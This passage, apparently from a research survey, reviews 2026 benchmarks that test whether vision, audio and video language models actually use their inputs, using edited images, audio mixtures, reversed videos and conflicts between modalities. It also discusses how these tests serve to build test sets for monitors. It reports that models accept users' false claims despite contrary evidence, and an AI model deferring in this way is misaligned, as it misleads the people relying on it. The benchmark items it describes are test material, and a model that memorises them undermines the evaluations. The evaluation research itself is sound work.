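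In one case, the model identified a sport as rugby from the oval ball. After the editor replaced the ball with a round soccer ball, the model still answered "rugby" and described the ball as oval. The answer might be defensible, since the ball was on a kicking tee, but the explanation is wrong. Ding and colleagues accept an unchanged answer if other evidence supports it and the explanation no longer cites the altered detail. They treat a failure as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful, without taking a pass as proof of faithfulness.

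The language model that scores the answers uses the edit instructions as if the image model had carried them out. If an edit only partly worked, a model that describes the picture accurately can lose points. Replacing the language model that extracts the details and scores the answers lowered Gemini's result from about 0.60 to 0.53, while replacing the image editor changed it by only about 0.01. A reusable test set also needs expected answers fixed in advance, but this method gives each model different edits, and the scorer decides whether an answer should have changed only after the model has given it.

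### SABRE's stress tests

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SABRE*, did fix the answers in advance. They built four sets of 100 cases in which the picture conflicts with what a model would expect:

- Context puts an unexpected object in a familiar scene, such as a toaster in place of a laboratory microscope.
- Texture gives an object the wrong material, such as a furry surface on a ceramic mug.
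- Attribute changes a familiar number, such as a chair's legs from four to five.
- Language Elicitation has questions that the picture can't answer, such as what is inside a closed box. The correct option is "unknown".

Six recent models averaged between 17.8 and 31.3 percent across the four sets. Context was the hardest set. In one of its cases, a bagel replaces a roll of tape on a warehouse shelf, and the model must answer four yes-or-no questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all 100 Context cases, with the tape and bagel as the example.

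| Question | Correct answer | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: is the tape visible? | Yes | 97 | 99 | 72 |
| Original: is the bagel visible? | No | 82 | 67 | 94 |
| Edited: is the tape visible? | No | 0 | 3 | 33 |
| Edited: is the bagel visible? | Yes | 86 | 82 | 52 |
| All four correct | | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 usually reported the new object but also reported the one that had been removed. Expectations about the scene probably contribute to this error. A tendency to answer "yes" may also contribute, since GPT-5.4 reported the new object in a third of the original pictures, where it was absent. An open-ended question, such as "What is on the lower shelf?", would help separate these two causes.

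Lan and colleagues discarded every candidate that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered correctly, so these scores don't indicate how often models ignore pictures in general. Gemini still scored 52 percent on Texture, perhaps because people revised some cases after the filtering. This kind of filter suits a stress test but not a test set for monitors, which also needs many cases where the model followed the picture.

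Human review is still a good part of the work. Lan and colleagues estimate that 100 candidates for Context yield about 40 finished cases. Half of the candidates pass the filter, and of those 50, reviewers accept 30 as they are, accept 10 after repairs and reject 10. At that rate, 100 finished cases cost $43 to $55 in model fees and take 1.5 to 2.9 hours of human work.

Their repair tool sends only a small patch of the picture to the image model and blends the result back in, so the rest stays the same. Twenty people compared it with three other methods for removing objects and preferred it in 374 of 400 comparisons. Repairing patches also leaves fewer traces for a monitor to learn than redrawing the whole picture does.

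### Questions that a model can answer without the picture

Before editing a picture, the tester should find out how the model answers without it. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran this no-image baseline on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and the Pro versions of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, using three medical and three general benchmarks. They removed the images or video frames, left the prompts unchanged, and calculated

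mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

GPT-5.1 correctly answered 61.5 percent of 1,042 questions about microscope images with the images and 43.8 percent without them, so it kept 71 percent of its accuracy. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it did better than the leading multimodal models and the average radiologist.

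The mirage score should be compared with the score that guessing would produce. The microscope questions have five options, so a model that got 61.5 percent right with images and guessed at random without them would still have a mirage score of about 33 percent. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess, so a baseline with that instruction can underestimate how much a model can answer from text.

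Newer models also do fairly well without images. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6-Luna's accuracy was 88.4 percent with the image and 54.3 percent without it. The size of the drop depends on the questions. Removing the image lowered models' accuracy by 34 to 61 percentage points on the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026).

If a model can answer a question without the picture, as with the iPhone's launch date, a correct answer does not show that it used the picture. Asadi and colleagues therefore propose deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without images. This removed 74 to 77 percent of the questions in three benchmarks, but some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49 percent of the questions. *Teaching Vision-Language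 Models to Decline* (2026) reports that, for 2,190 of 4,751 questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, and some of these answers may also have been lucky guesses.

A test set for monitors needs many of these questions, just as it needs facts that the model could give unaided. Deleting the questions makes sense for comparing models' visual ability, but someone testing a monitor should instead edit each picture so that the question has a new correct answer that differs from the model's guess. A model that switches to the new answer has very probably used the picture.

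Scoring the original and edited pictures as a pair also helps, because a model that ignores the picture gives the same answer twice and cannot be right both times. On 594 pairs from Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1 was right on 54.4 percent of the originals, 79.6 percent of the edited pictures and 43.4 percent of the pairs. They interpret such low pair scores as a sign that models rely on shortcuts. However, if success on the two pictures were independent, the pair score would be 0.544 × 0.796 = 43.3 percent, almost exactly the observed figure, so the score alone does not show that the model ignored the edits. The higher accuracy on the edited pictures also suggests that editing often made the relevant detail easier to see.

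Sun and colleagues also replaced the question with one unrelated to the edited region, which serves the same purpose as recoloring the car in the traffic-light example. DeepSeek's pair score on these questions was 64.3 percent.

### Edited, rendered and natural pictures

Testers can also render scenes with 3D software or look for pairs of real photographs.

| Type of pair | Realism | Control | Certainty of the label |
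|---|---|---|---|
| Generated edit | Usually looks like a photo but may contain traces of editing | Moderate, since other details may change | Low until people have checked both pictures |
| Rendered scene | Often looks artificial | High, since the software can change one object and redraw the rest identically | High, since the scene file contains the answer, provided the object is visible |
| Matched photographs | High | Low, since two photographs differ in many ways | As good as the human labels |

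For medical images, matched pairs may be the safest choice because only specialists can judge whether an image model has drawn a convincing disease. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaces each X-ray with another real one that has the opposite label. Because the two X-rays also differ in many other ways, the study swaps in unrelated images for comparison.

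Generated edits are the most flexible, but doubts about their realism are hard to settle. Lan and colleagues repeated the Attribute test with edits to 20 real photographs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 30 percent right, compared with 26 percent for edits to generated pictures. With only 20 cases, its true accuracy on edited photographs could be from about 15 to 52 percent. An image model edited both kinds of picture, so the comparison tests only whether the starting picture matters.

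### What an unchanged answer can mean

Suppose the traffic light is now green, people have confirmed the edit, and the model still answers "red". The model may not have detected the change, for example because the light is too small. It may have detected the green light but relied on learned expectations instead. Or other evidence in the picture may still support the old answer, which is unlikely for a question about the light's color but quite likely for "Should the driver stop?". Ding and colleagues give the example of a model that recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield. Removing the headlights should not change its answer.

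Several studies suggest that models often detect a change in an image but still give the familiar answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested ten models on pictures such as a blue banana. A simple classifier could read "blue" from a model's hidden states about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined pictures of things with unusual numbers of parts. When two Qwen models gave the familiar number, classifiers still assigned the correct number a probability above 50 percent at some middle layer in 49.8 percent of cases for the smaller model and 62.5 percent for the larger. As with Kong and Li's classifiers, this shows that the information was present, but not that the model could have used it.

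In *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), five models answered questions about the visual evidence correctly but still did worse on the final question when the wording strongly suggested a particular answer. Rewording the text to weaken that suggestion, while still describing the same visual details, could change the final answer.

Follow-up questions can help separate the three explanations. If the model can't identify the light's color even in an enlarged crop, it probably didn't detect the change. If it correctly identifies the light as green but still answers that the driver should stop, the tester can remove the pedestrian and any other reason to stop. If the answer then changes, the model was relying on that other evidence. An unchanged answer suggests that the model disregarded the color it had identified.

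The causal label for the original edit is 0 in all three cases, but the tester should record the explanation next to it.

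## Editing sound and video

Unlike a photograph, a recording unfolds over time, so the answer to a question about it may depend on which of two events came first or when a sound started. The answer may also depend on a speaker's tone or on whether a particular sound is present among several that overlap.

Most questions about what somebody said can also be answered from a transcript alone, and many questions about a video, such as where it takes place, can be answered from a single frame. To test whether a model used the sound or the motion, a tester needs two versions of a recording that have the same transcript or set of frames but different correct answers.

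### Removing one sound from a mixture

In *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, Zhang, Li and Du (2026) mixed two or three short recordings of everyday sounds and asked eight audio models whether one of the sounds, the target, was present. They then deleted either the target, which changes the correct answer to "no", or one of the other sounds, which leaves it at "yes". They had made the mixtures themselves, so they could remove one recording without changing the others.

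Their test, called TRACE, compares scores instead of answers. The score is

M = log p(yes) − log p(no),

and the model answers "yes" if M is above 0. In one case, Qwen3-Omni-30B correctly reported a creaking door in a mixture of a door and footsteps.

| Version | Correct answer | M |
|---|---|---|
| Door and footsteps | Yes | 3.63 |
| Footsteps only | No | 2.87 |
| Door only | Yes | 0.88 |

Deleting the door, which was the target, lowered the score to 2.87, so a tester who removed only the target might conclude that the model had used it. But deleting the footsteps lowered the score much further, to 0.88. No single cut-off classifies all three versions correctly, because any cut-off low enough to accept 0.88 also accepts 2.87. Zhang and colleagues call this a ranking failure, which occurs when H, the lowest score with the target present minus the score without it, is zero or negative. Here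 H = 0.88 − 2.87 = −1.99.

Across 3,456 mixtures, the models gave 18,911 correct answers. In 27.3 percent of these cases, they still answered "yes" after the target sound was deleted, so a causal label based on the answer would be 0. Only 6.3 percent of the correct answers were ranking failures. In most of the remaining cases where the answer stayed "yes", deleting the sound moved the score in the right direction but not past zero. Some of these wrong answers probably reflect a general tendency to say "yes", since the models reported 23.6 percent of sounds that were absent from the mixture.

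Checking only whether the score falls when the target disappears would have missed 42.5 percent of the ranking failures. The failure rate rose from 4.9 to 8.4 percent as the target became quieter relative to the other sounds, counting only questions that the models answered correctly at every level. Deleting a sound also makes the clip quieter, but the rise was similar (5.2 to 8.0 percent) when Zhang and colleagues restored the original loudness.

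The labels for single cases are less reliable than these totals. When Zhang and colleagues changed which letter stood for "yes", the verdict on whether a case was a ranking failure stayed the same in 92.4 percent of comparable pairs. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most cases are not failures under either format, and the kappa was only 0.71.

### Changing the order or number of sounds

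*TRACE* (Morais, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an unrelated benchmark with the same name. It has 7,000 questions about whether a sound occurs in a ten-second synthetic scene, how many times it occurs and which of two sounds comes first. A program places the sounds on a timeline, so it can edit the timeline and compute the new answer. The benchmark includes 698 edits to the relevant events, such as removing a sound, repeating it or reversing the order of two sounds. Another 2,302 edits, such as changing the background or the volume, leave the answer the same.

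Of the five models tested, Qwen3-Omni responded best to edits that changed the correct answer, but it changed its own answer after only 45.9 percent of them. Audio Flamingo Next did so after 22.8 percent. The models also changed their answers after 9.3 to 20.1 percent of the answer-preserving edits, so some of the apparent responses to new evidence may be instability.

Morais and colleagues also measured which moments influenced each answer. They silenced half-second windows in various combinations and used Shapley values to divide the credit for the answer among the windows. They call an answer grounded if the relevant sounds received more credit per second than the clip as a whole. Between 66.6 and 72.5 percent of the wrong answers were grounded, compared with 69.1 to 73.1 percent of all answers. A monitor that checks only whether the right moment influenced the answer would therefore give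 almost no warning of a misread sound. These figures are reliable only as averages, because each explanation uses about five random orderings of the windows.

### The same words in a different tone

Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested models that judge voice assistants' replies. Paralinguistic evidence is how somebody speaks, including tone, pitch and rhythm. Each test item has two recordings of the same words and two possible replies, one suited to each recording. The words fit both recordings, so the sound and text don't conflict. A judge that uses only the words has no reason to choose differently for the two recordings, and if it picks the same reply for both, it will be right exactly half the time.

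One set has 189 short utterances, each spoken with two different emotions, such as anger and sadness. The other has conversations in which the user becomes frustrated at one of two points. A caller might sound annoyed after a failed restaurant booking or only after a later mistake about a taxi, and the better reply addresses whichever failure caused the annoyance.

Eleven models judged one recording at a time. Most also took an easier test in which they received both recordings and matched them to the replies. The table shows the best model's result on each matching test when the prompts drew attention to the speaker's emotion.

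| Test set | Model | One recording | Both recordings | Median person, one recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single utterances | Gemini 3 Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 63% |
| Timing of frustration | Gemini 3 Flash | 53.0% | 79.4% | 90% |

Comparing two recordings is easier than judging one, even for an ideal listener. But under the standard model in signal detection theory, an unbiased judge that scores 65.3 percent on single recordings should score only about 71 percent on pairs. Gemini 3 Pro could evidently detect much more in the recordings than it used when judging them one at a time. A tester who used only the matching format would greatly overestimate how well the model uses tone in practice.

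The human results raise doubts about some of the labels. On single utterances, the seven independent listeners scored between 54 and 72 percent, while one of the paper's authors scored 100 percent on 25 items. If most people can't tell which reply fits, a model that chooses the reply labeled wrong may not be ignoring the evidence. The labels for the timing of frustration are much more convincing, since every listener scored at least 87.5 percent.

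To find out where the judges failed, Miller and colleagues also asked them to identify the speaker's emotion and, separately, to choose the better reply when given the emotion in writing. Even when Gemini 3 Pro did both correctly for a single utterance, it chose the wrong reply 26 percent of the time in the actual test. GPT-4o more often failed to identify the emotion. The recordings were synthetic, but replacing them with human speech in the single-utterance set produced a very similar pattern of successes and failures.

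### Questions that a recording does not answer

Synthetic speech had a much larger effect in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked questions that the recording did not answer, so the correct response was to decline. They compared Qwen2-Audio, which processes sound directly, with a cascade, in which one model transcribes the recording and a second answers from the transcript.

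On the first test set, which used synthetic speech, the cascade invented answers to 2.5 percent of the unanswerable questions and Qwen2-Audio to 17.5 percent, even though the prompt allowed both to say they didn't know. Since the cascade's transcript came from the same audio, it seemed that Qwen2-Audio had the necessary information but reasoned badly about it. The cascade lost its advantage on a second set, with human readers and questions written by people, where the rates were 67.7 and 69.8 percent.

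To find the cause, Nesterenko and colleagues asked each of 214 questions about both a synthetic and a human recording of the same passage. The cascade's rate of invented answers rose from 11.1 percent with synthetic speech to 65.9 percent with human speech. Qwen2-Audio's rate was 78.6 percent with synthetic speech and 72.2 percent with human speech, a difference that could be due to chance. The cascade had done well at first largely because synthetic speech is easy to transcribe. With human readers, it made errors such as transcribing "Monterey" as "Ontario". Qwen2-Audio had done well because the first set's unanswerable questions, which a model had written, were easier to recognize.

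People had verified the first set carefully, but checking items one by one cannot show that the whole set is too easy. Testers who use synthetic speech because they can control it precisely should therefore repeat part of the test with human voices.

The study also tested a white-box monitor, a linear probe on Qwen2-Audio's hidden states just before the model wrote its first word. The probe predicted which unanswerable questions the model would answer anyway, with an AUROC of 0.773. Measuring how much ten sampled answers disagreed gave an AUROC of 0.506, because the model was consistent across all ten samples on 92 percent of these questions. The probe's result is uncertain because it was the best of 16 versions and only 25 of the 235 questions were in the smaller class. The probe also predicts only whether the model will answer, not whether the answer came from the recording.

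### Reversing, mirroring and re-splicing video

Some video edits need no generated images. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DyBench, a test set built from 1,507 pairs of videos. The researchers played clips backwards, mirrored them, or joined the same two segments in the opposite order.

Such an edit changes the answer to some questions but not others. Suppose one clip shows a drawer sliding open to the right, and another, filmed from above, shows a cook stirring soup clockwise.

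| Question | Original | Reversed | Mirrored | Reversed and mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the drawer opening or closing? | Opening | Closing | Opening | Closing |
| Is the drawer moving left or right? | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Is the cook stirring or pouring? | Stirring | Stirring | Stirring | Stirring |
| Is the spoon moving clockwise? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

When a clip of someone opening a drawer is reversed, it shows them closing it, but a reversed clip of stirring still shows stirring. Reversing the soup clip therefore preserves the answer to the question about the activity but changes the answer to the question about the spoon. The last column shows that two edits can cancel each other out.

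Whether an edit changes the answer also depends on the clip's content. If somebody opens a drawer and then closes it, the reversed clip also shows the drawer opening and then closing. Du and colleagues used a language model to sort their training questions by whether reversal or mirroring would change the answer, but the model read only the text, so it could not detect a case like this. For DyBench, people confirmed that the two videos in every pair had the same content, that nothing else relevant to the question had changed, and that each video had one clear answer.

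A pair counts as correct only if the model answers both videos correctly.

| Correct pairs (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions | 92.3 | 66.0 | 11.1 |
| Direction of movement | 36.8 | 9.6 | 6.3 |
| Order of two events | 84.3 | 57.0 | 25.0 |
| All pairs | 71.7 | 44.9 | 13.3 |

With a single frame, shuffled frames or no video, both models got fewer than 8 percent of the pairs right. This is good evidence that answering the questions requires knowing the order of the frames. The scores are below chance because a model that relies on the scene or the wording tends to repeat its answer across a pair.

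The edited videos were also harder than the originals. GPT-5.1 was right on 76.7 percent of the originals and 63.7 percent of all the videos, so its accuracy on the edited half was 2 × 63.7 − 76.7 = 50.7 percent. Its answers may have followed the usual direction of events, or the reversed clips, such as smoke sinking back into a chimney, may have been confusing in other ways. Testing it on the same reversed clips with questions whose answers don't change under reversal would help separate these explanations.

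### Generating both videos

Reversal cannot turn folding a dress into choosing one. For such changes, testers can generate both videos from the same starting picture.

*No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 pairs of 15-second videos in which the background stays nearly the same while the action or object changes. Some pairs instead reverse the whole sequence. Pairs in the same scene averaged 0.94 on a similarity measure, compared with 0.21 for random pairs. The measurement covers only the first frame of each five-second clip, so it would not detect later background changes, but reviewers also removed pairs with visible drift. Other reviewers checked the stories, the clips and all 11,523 questions. On the yes-or-no questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.2 percent and people scored 74.3 percent under a strict scoring rule that requires whole sets of answers to be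 right.

In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) started each set of clips from one frame of a real video. A language model generated several actions that could follow, an image editor created the final frame of each, and a video model generated about three seconds of movement between the first and last frames. For questions about order, they joined clips from the same starting frame in different sequences. They made about 26,000 pairs for training and another 2,910 for testing.

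Ten people reviewed a sample of 300 test items. They judged 87.8 percent of the labels correct, 6.8 percent ambiguous and 5.4 percent wrong. The share judged correct was lowest, at 81.1 percent, for questions that required a full list of actions in order. The reviewers also rated 12 percent of the videos poor or very poor.

Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the generated videos may give models a shortcut. The risk should be smaller for the questions about order, because both versions contain the same clips and therefore the same flaws. When the action changes, the two clips may have different flaws. Generating several clips of the same action would provide a placebo, because the flaws could vary while the action stayed the same.

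### The REVEAL stress tests

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (T V, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) reports five kinds of stress test on 12 models, though not every test covered every model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't represent current systems. The table gives results from four of the five kinds. The human scores come from smaller samples.

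| Task | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Name the camera's movement (guessing gives 16.7%) | 98% | 24.3% |
| Reject a false claim about the video (guessing gives 50%) | 89.6% | 78.9% |
| Follow cooking steps shown in an unusual order | 94.9% | 69.1% |
| Decline to answer when the video is black | 100% | 56.8% |
| Notice shuffled frames, cuts or mixed scenes | 97% | 30.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on every task except the black video, where it declined to answer only 9.3 percent of the time and otherwise tended to give the recipe's usual order. Yet it was right on 69.1 percent of the reordered videos, where the usual order is wrong. A model can therefore rely on expectations when it has no evidence and still use evidence when it is available.

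The fifth kind of test split each frame's content among four partly blacked-out frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about time fell from 74 to 8 percent, while people kept 97 percent of their correct answers.

T V and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell forward from reversed videos using the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to find where information about time is lost. Accuracy was 73.1 percent at the vision encoder, 67.9 percent in an early layer of the language model and 51.4 percent in a later one (guessing gives 50 percent). They conclude that the model encodes the direction of time and then discards it. However, the classifiers for the language model used only the last visual position, so the information may have survived at other positions. A white-box monitor that reads a single late position could likewise miss evidence that the model still encodes.

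T V and colleagues list several missing controls. All the claims in the false-claim test were false, so a model that rejects few of them may be deferring to the user or agreeing with everything. The models also received different numbers of frames, which matters for any test that depends on a brief event.

### Events between the sampled frames

Video models usually receive a limited number of frames taken at regular intervals. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, studied what happens when an event falls between two of those frames. If a video lasts L seconds and the model receives k frames, the interval between frames is L/k. For an event of length d, the coverage ratio is

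ρ = d ÷ (L/k) = dk/L.

The sampling can miss the event entirely if ρ, the event's length divided by the interval between sampled frames, is below 1. Suppose a model receives 64 frames of a ten-minute video, or one about every 9.4 seconds. A three-second event has ρ = 3 × 64 ÷ 600 = 0.32, so if it occurs at a random moment, it has a 32 percent chance of appearing in at least one frame.

Cao and colleagues inserted two short actions into a longer background video and made a twin with the actions swapped. A user's claim about which came first is then true for one video and false for the other. This supplies the control that the REVEAL test lacked. They also shifted the sampling times, without changing the number of frames, so that the frames showed both actions or neither. Their measure is

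J = share of true claims accepted − share of false claims accepted.

When the frames miss both actions, the twins look identical to the model, so it must accept true and false claims at the same rate, and J is 0 however well it uses evidence. Frames that catch even one of the two positions differ between the twins, because each twin has a different action there.

When the frames showed both actions, five of the nine models tested could tell which came first, but four of those five still tended to accept the user's false claim. Only InternVL3 relied much on the order when the user had stated a claim. Removing the frames that showed the actions eliminated the difference in responses to true and false claims, but removing the same number of other frames did not.

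Since a model can answer confidently even when the frames show neither action, Cao and colleagues also propose a check that does not use the user's claim. It gives the model the sampled frames in their original order and then in reverse, and compares the probability of "A came first". A model that assigns 90 percent both times is relying on an expectation, whereas a drop from 90 to 10 percent means the order of the frames determined the answer. When the difference is small, the system samples more frames or declines to answer. For models that could read the order, this raised accuracy to between 92 and 100 percent. The check cannot detect a model that reads the order correctly but still agrees with a user who is wrong.

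### Labeling what the model received

If a tester swaps two events that the frames missed, the model's answer stays the same. A label based on the video file would record that the model wrongly ignored the evidence, although the model never had it. The label should instead refer to what the model received. If s(e) is the part of the evidence e that remains after sampling and other processing, then the normative label N is 1 only if

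A(q, s(e)) ≠ A(q, s(e′)),

where A is again the correct answer under the task rule. If s(e) and s(e′) are identical, N is 0, and under a rule to answer only from the video, the right response to both is that the frames don't show the order. The user still has a badly served question, but the fault lies in the sampling. A monitor for the whole system should report that fault, while a monitor of the model's use of evidence should not.

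The rule also applies to sound. Qwen2-Audio processes only 30 seconds of audio, so Nesterenko and colleagues trimmed every human recording to that length and kept an answerable question only if its answer was in those 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues converted the audio to 16,000 samples per second for most of their models, which removes everything above 8,000 hertz, including any edit made there. In a cascade, the second model receives only a transcript. If an angry recording and a sad one have the same transcript, that model cannot respond to the difference in tone.

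Testers should save the exact frames, timestamps, audio or transcript that the model received for the original and edited clips, and compare them before assigning a label. If they differ, testers should also check that the relevant event is still recognizable, since a single blurred frame may not show whether a drawer is opening or closing.

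## When image, sound and text disagree

A video's picture and sound usually support the same answer. If a clip shows a cello and plays its sound, a model that names the instrument correctly may have used either the picture or the sound. A tester can find out which by pairing the picture of the cello with the sound of a trumpet.

### How a conflict item labels itself

Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, built 1,000 three-way conflicts from XModBench, a benchmark that presents the same content as an image, a sound and a text. Each conflict takes its image, sound and text from different categories, such as vehicles, appliances and animals. The question asks what the example is mainly about, so its wording favors no source. An item might look like this:

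| Source | Content | Option it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "The bird is squawking" | Bird squawking |
| Image | Photo of a train | Train passing |
| Sound | Recording of a vacuum cleaner | Vacuum cleaning |

If the model picks the train, the image won. Nobody has to judge the answer, because exactly one source supports each option.

This label is reliable only if the model can recognize each source by itself. A model that can't identify the vacuum cleaner from its sound will appear to favor the other sources. Guessing also makes the label unreliable, because a model that guesses will pick the image a third of the time. *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems in MC², a set of 2,000 photos paired with contradictory text. All the models scored over 95 percent when given only the photo or only the text.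 The researchers also asked each conflict question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and dropped answers that changed. This removes only about half of the guesses, because a model that guesses will repeat its answer half the time.

### Speech against a false transcript

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) introduces ALME, a dataset of 57,602 conflicts between speech and text in eight languages. Each pairs a short recording with a transcript that has one wrong detail, such as "five cats" when the speaker says "three cats". The prompt warns that the transcript may be incorrect and tells the model to answer from the recording.

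| Model | Correct with audio only | Followed the false transcript | Followed it when a second transcript replaced the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 23.2% | 0.9% |
| Ultravox | 82.2% | 48.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen2-Audio | 77.9% | 63.2% | Not tested |

The last column is a control in which Billa replaced the recording with an automatic transcript, so the model had to choose between two texts. Gemini and GPT-4o then almost always followed the right one, which shows that they understood the instruction. The control leaves out the 6.7 percent of items for which the transcription software got the key detail wrong, but these items cannot explain the difference. Even if Gemini had followed the false transcript on all of them, it would still have followed it on about 10.6 percent of the rest.

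The wording of the prompt had a large effect. On the English and Japanese items, Gemini followed the false transcript 19.0 percent of the time under the standard prompt. The rate fell to 3.8 percent with a prompt describing the transcript as deliberately corrupted, and to 7.9 percent with an instruction to ignore it completely. Asking Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering raised the rate to 33.0 percent.

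Native speakers checked 40 items in each of three languages and judged 90 to 97.5 percent valid. Portuguese had the most invalid items, at 10 percent, which is close to the 10.3 percent rate at which Gemini followed the transcript in that language. The invalid items probably contribute little to that rate, however, because the control rate was below 2 percent in every language.

### Text dominance and image preference

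Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on MC² and found that most preferred text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, followed the photo in only 13.4 percent of its consistent answers. Yan and colleagues tested ten models that accept images, sound and text together, and found that eight preferred the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the image 72 percent of the time and the text 7 percent. Every model chose the sound less than 21 percent of the time.

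Differences between models explain only part of this disagreement. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the same four models on four sets of image-text conflicts. One was CLASH (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025), made to test whether models detect when a caption contradicts a photo about an object or one of its attributes. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the image and the percentage that matched the text.

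| Model (image / text) | MMCD | MC² | CLASH | CorrelationQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93 / 7 | 47 / 42 | 67 / 28 | 20 / 51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 / 93 | 33 / 55 | 51 / 45 | 22 / 47 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 98 / 2 | 33 / 55 | 46 / 50 | 18 / 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 37 / 63 | 30 / 57 | 62 / 33 | 18 / 49 |

No model preferred the same source on all four sets. Results can conflict even for the same model on the same set. In a sample of 100 MC² items, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the image in 56.3 percent of the answers that matched either source. The same share calculated from Pan and colleagues' results is 37 percent (32.7 ÷ (32.7 + 55.25)). With only the image, the model's accuracy was 84 percent in Pan and colleagues' test and over 95 percent in Zhang and colleagues' test, so the two groups probably asked or scored the questions differently.

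Adding a third source can also change which of the other two a model follows. In Yan and colleagues' test with conflicting images, sound and text, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5 each followed the text 52 percent of the time. In a test with only images and text, both followed the image more often.

### The form and legibility of the evidence

An image can show a dog or the written words "this is a dog", and a recording can contain barking or a spoken sentence. In *Tri-PvP*, Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 combinations of conflicting image, audio and text. They made four versions of each, in which the image was either a photo or a written claim and the audio was either a natural recording or a spoken claim.

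Models followed the image most often in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four versions. The form of the evidence still had a strong effect. When the audio was a spoken claim, replacing the photo with a written claim lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of following the image from 49.7 to 12.7 percent. When the image was a photo, replacing the natural recording with a spoken claim raised Gemma 4's rate of following the audio from 0.9 to 25.4 percent. Piao and colleagues suggest that this is because developers often train audio encoders to recognize speech.

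Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, either as text or as pictures of the same text. Most models followed the picture slightly more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest difference, following the picture 2.5 times as often as the text on one of two datasets. Qwen2.5-VL also followed the picture slightly more often, but it followed the text clearly more often when the researchers prepared its images the way LLaVA's software does. The change may simply have made the words harder to read.

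Pan and colleagues tested the effect of legibility by blurring the photos in MC². When Qwen3-VL saw only the photo, its accuracy fell from 85 to 65 percent at the strongest blur. When contradictory text was also present, the share of answers that followed the photo fell from 47 to 3 percent. Reduced legibility can therefore nearly eliminate a source's influence, even when the model can still usually read that source when it is the only input.

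### The order of the evidence

Many tests always present the sources in the same order, so an apparent preference for text may be a preference for whichever source comes last. *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. In one example, a manager says in a recording that a meeting is at 9 a.m., but the user writes 8 a.m. and asks the assistant to follow the recording. Every test prompt began with an instruction to answer from the attachment. The attachment and a false description came next, in either order, followed by the question.

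The researchers tested three vision models on two sets of images and three speech models on two sets of recordings. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, putting the image or recording last made the model choose the answer it supported more often, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. When unrelated text replaced the false description, the change was between −2.1 and +5.8 points, so the effect comes mostly from the conflict between the description and the image or recording.

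Order explains only part of text dominance. In six of the 12 combinations, models chose the attachment's answer less than half the time in both orders. In three others, they chose it more than half the time in both orders. Order changed which source's answer they chose more often in only the remaining three.

An earlier paper, *Words or Vision*, reported that a model followed the text more when the image came last. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the position of the instructions, which had moved with the text. On 807 questions, putting the image last lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rate of following the image by 28.6 points under the earlier procedure, but raised it by 9.5 points when the instructions stayed at the beginning.

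Lee and colleagues also gave models two conflicting passages, one as text and one as a picture. Reversing the order of the passages changed the preferred form for 8 of the 13 models on one dataset and 6 on the other. They conclude that modality preference is an artifact of the evaluation setup. This is too strong, because on both datasets, whichever passage came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 favored the picture and two LLaVA models favored the text.

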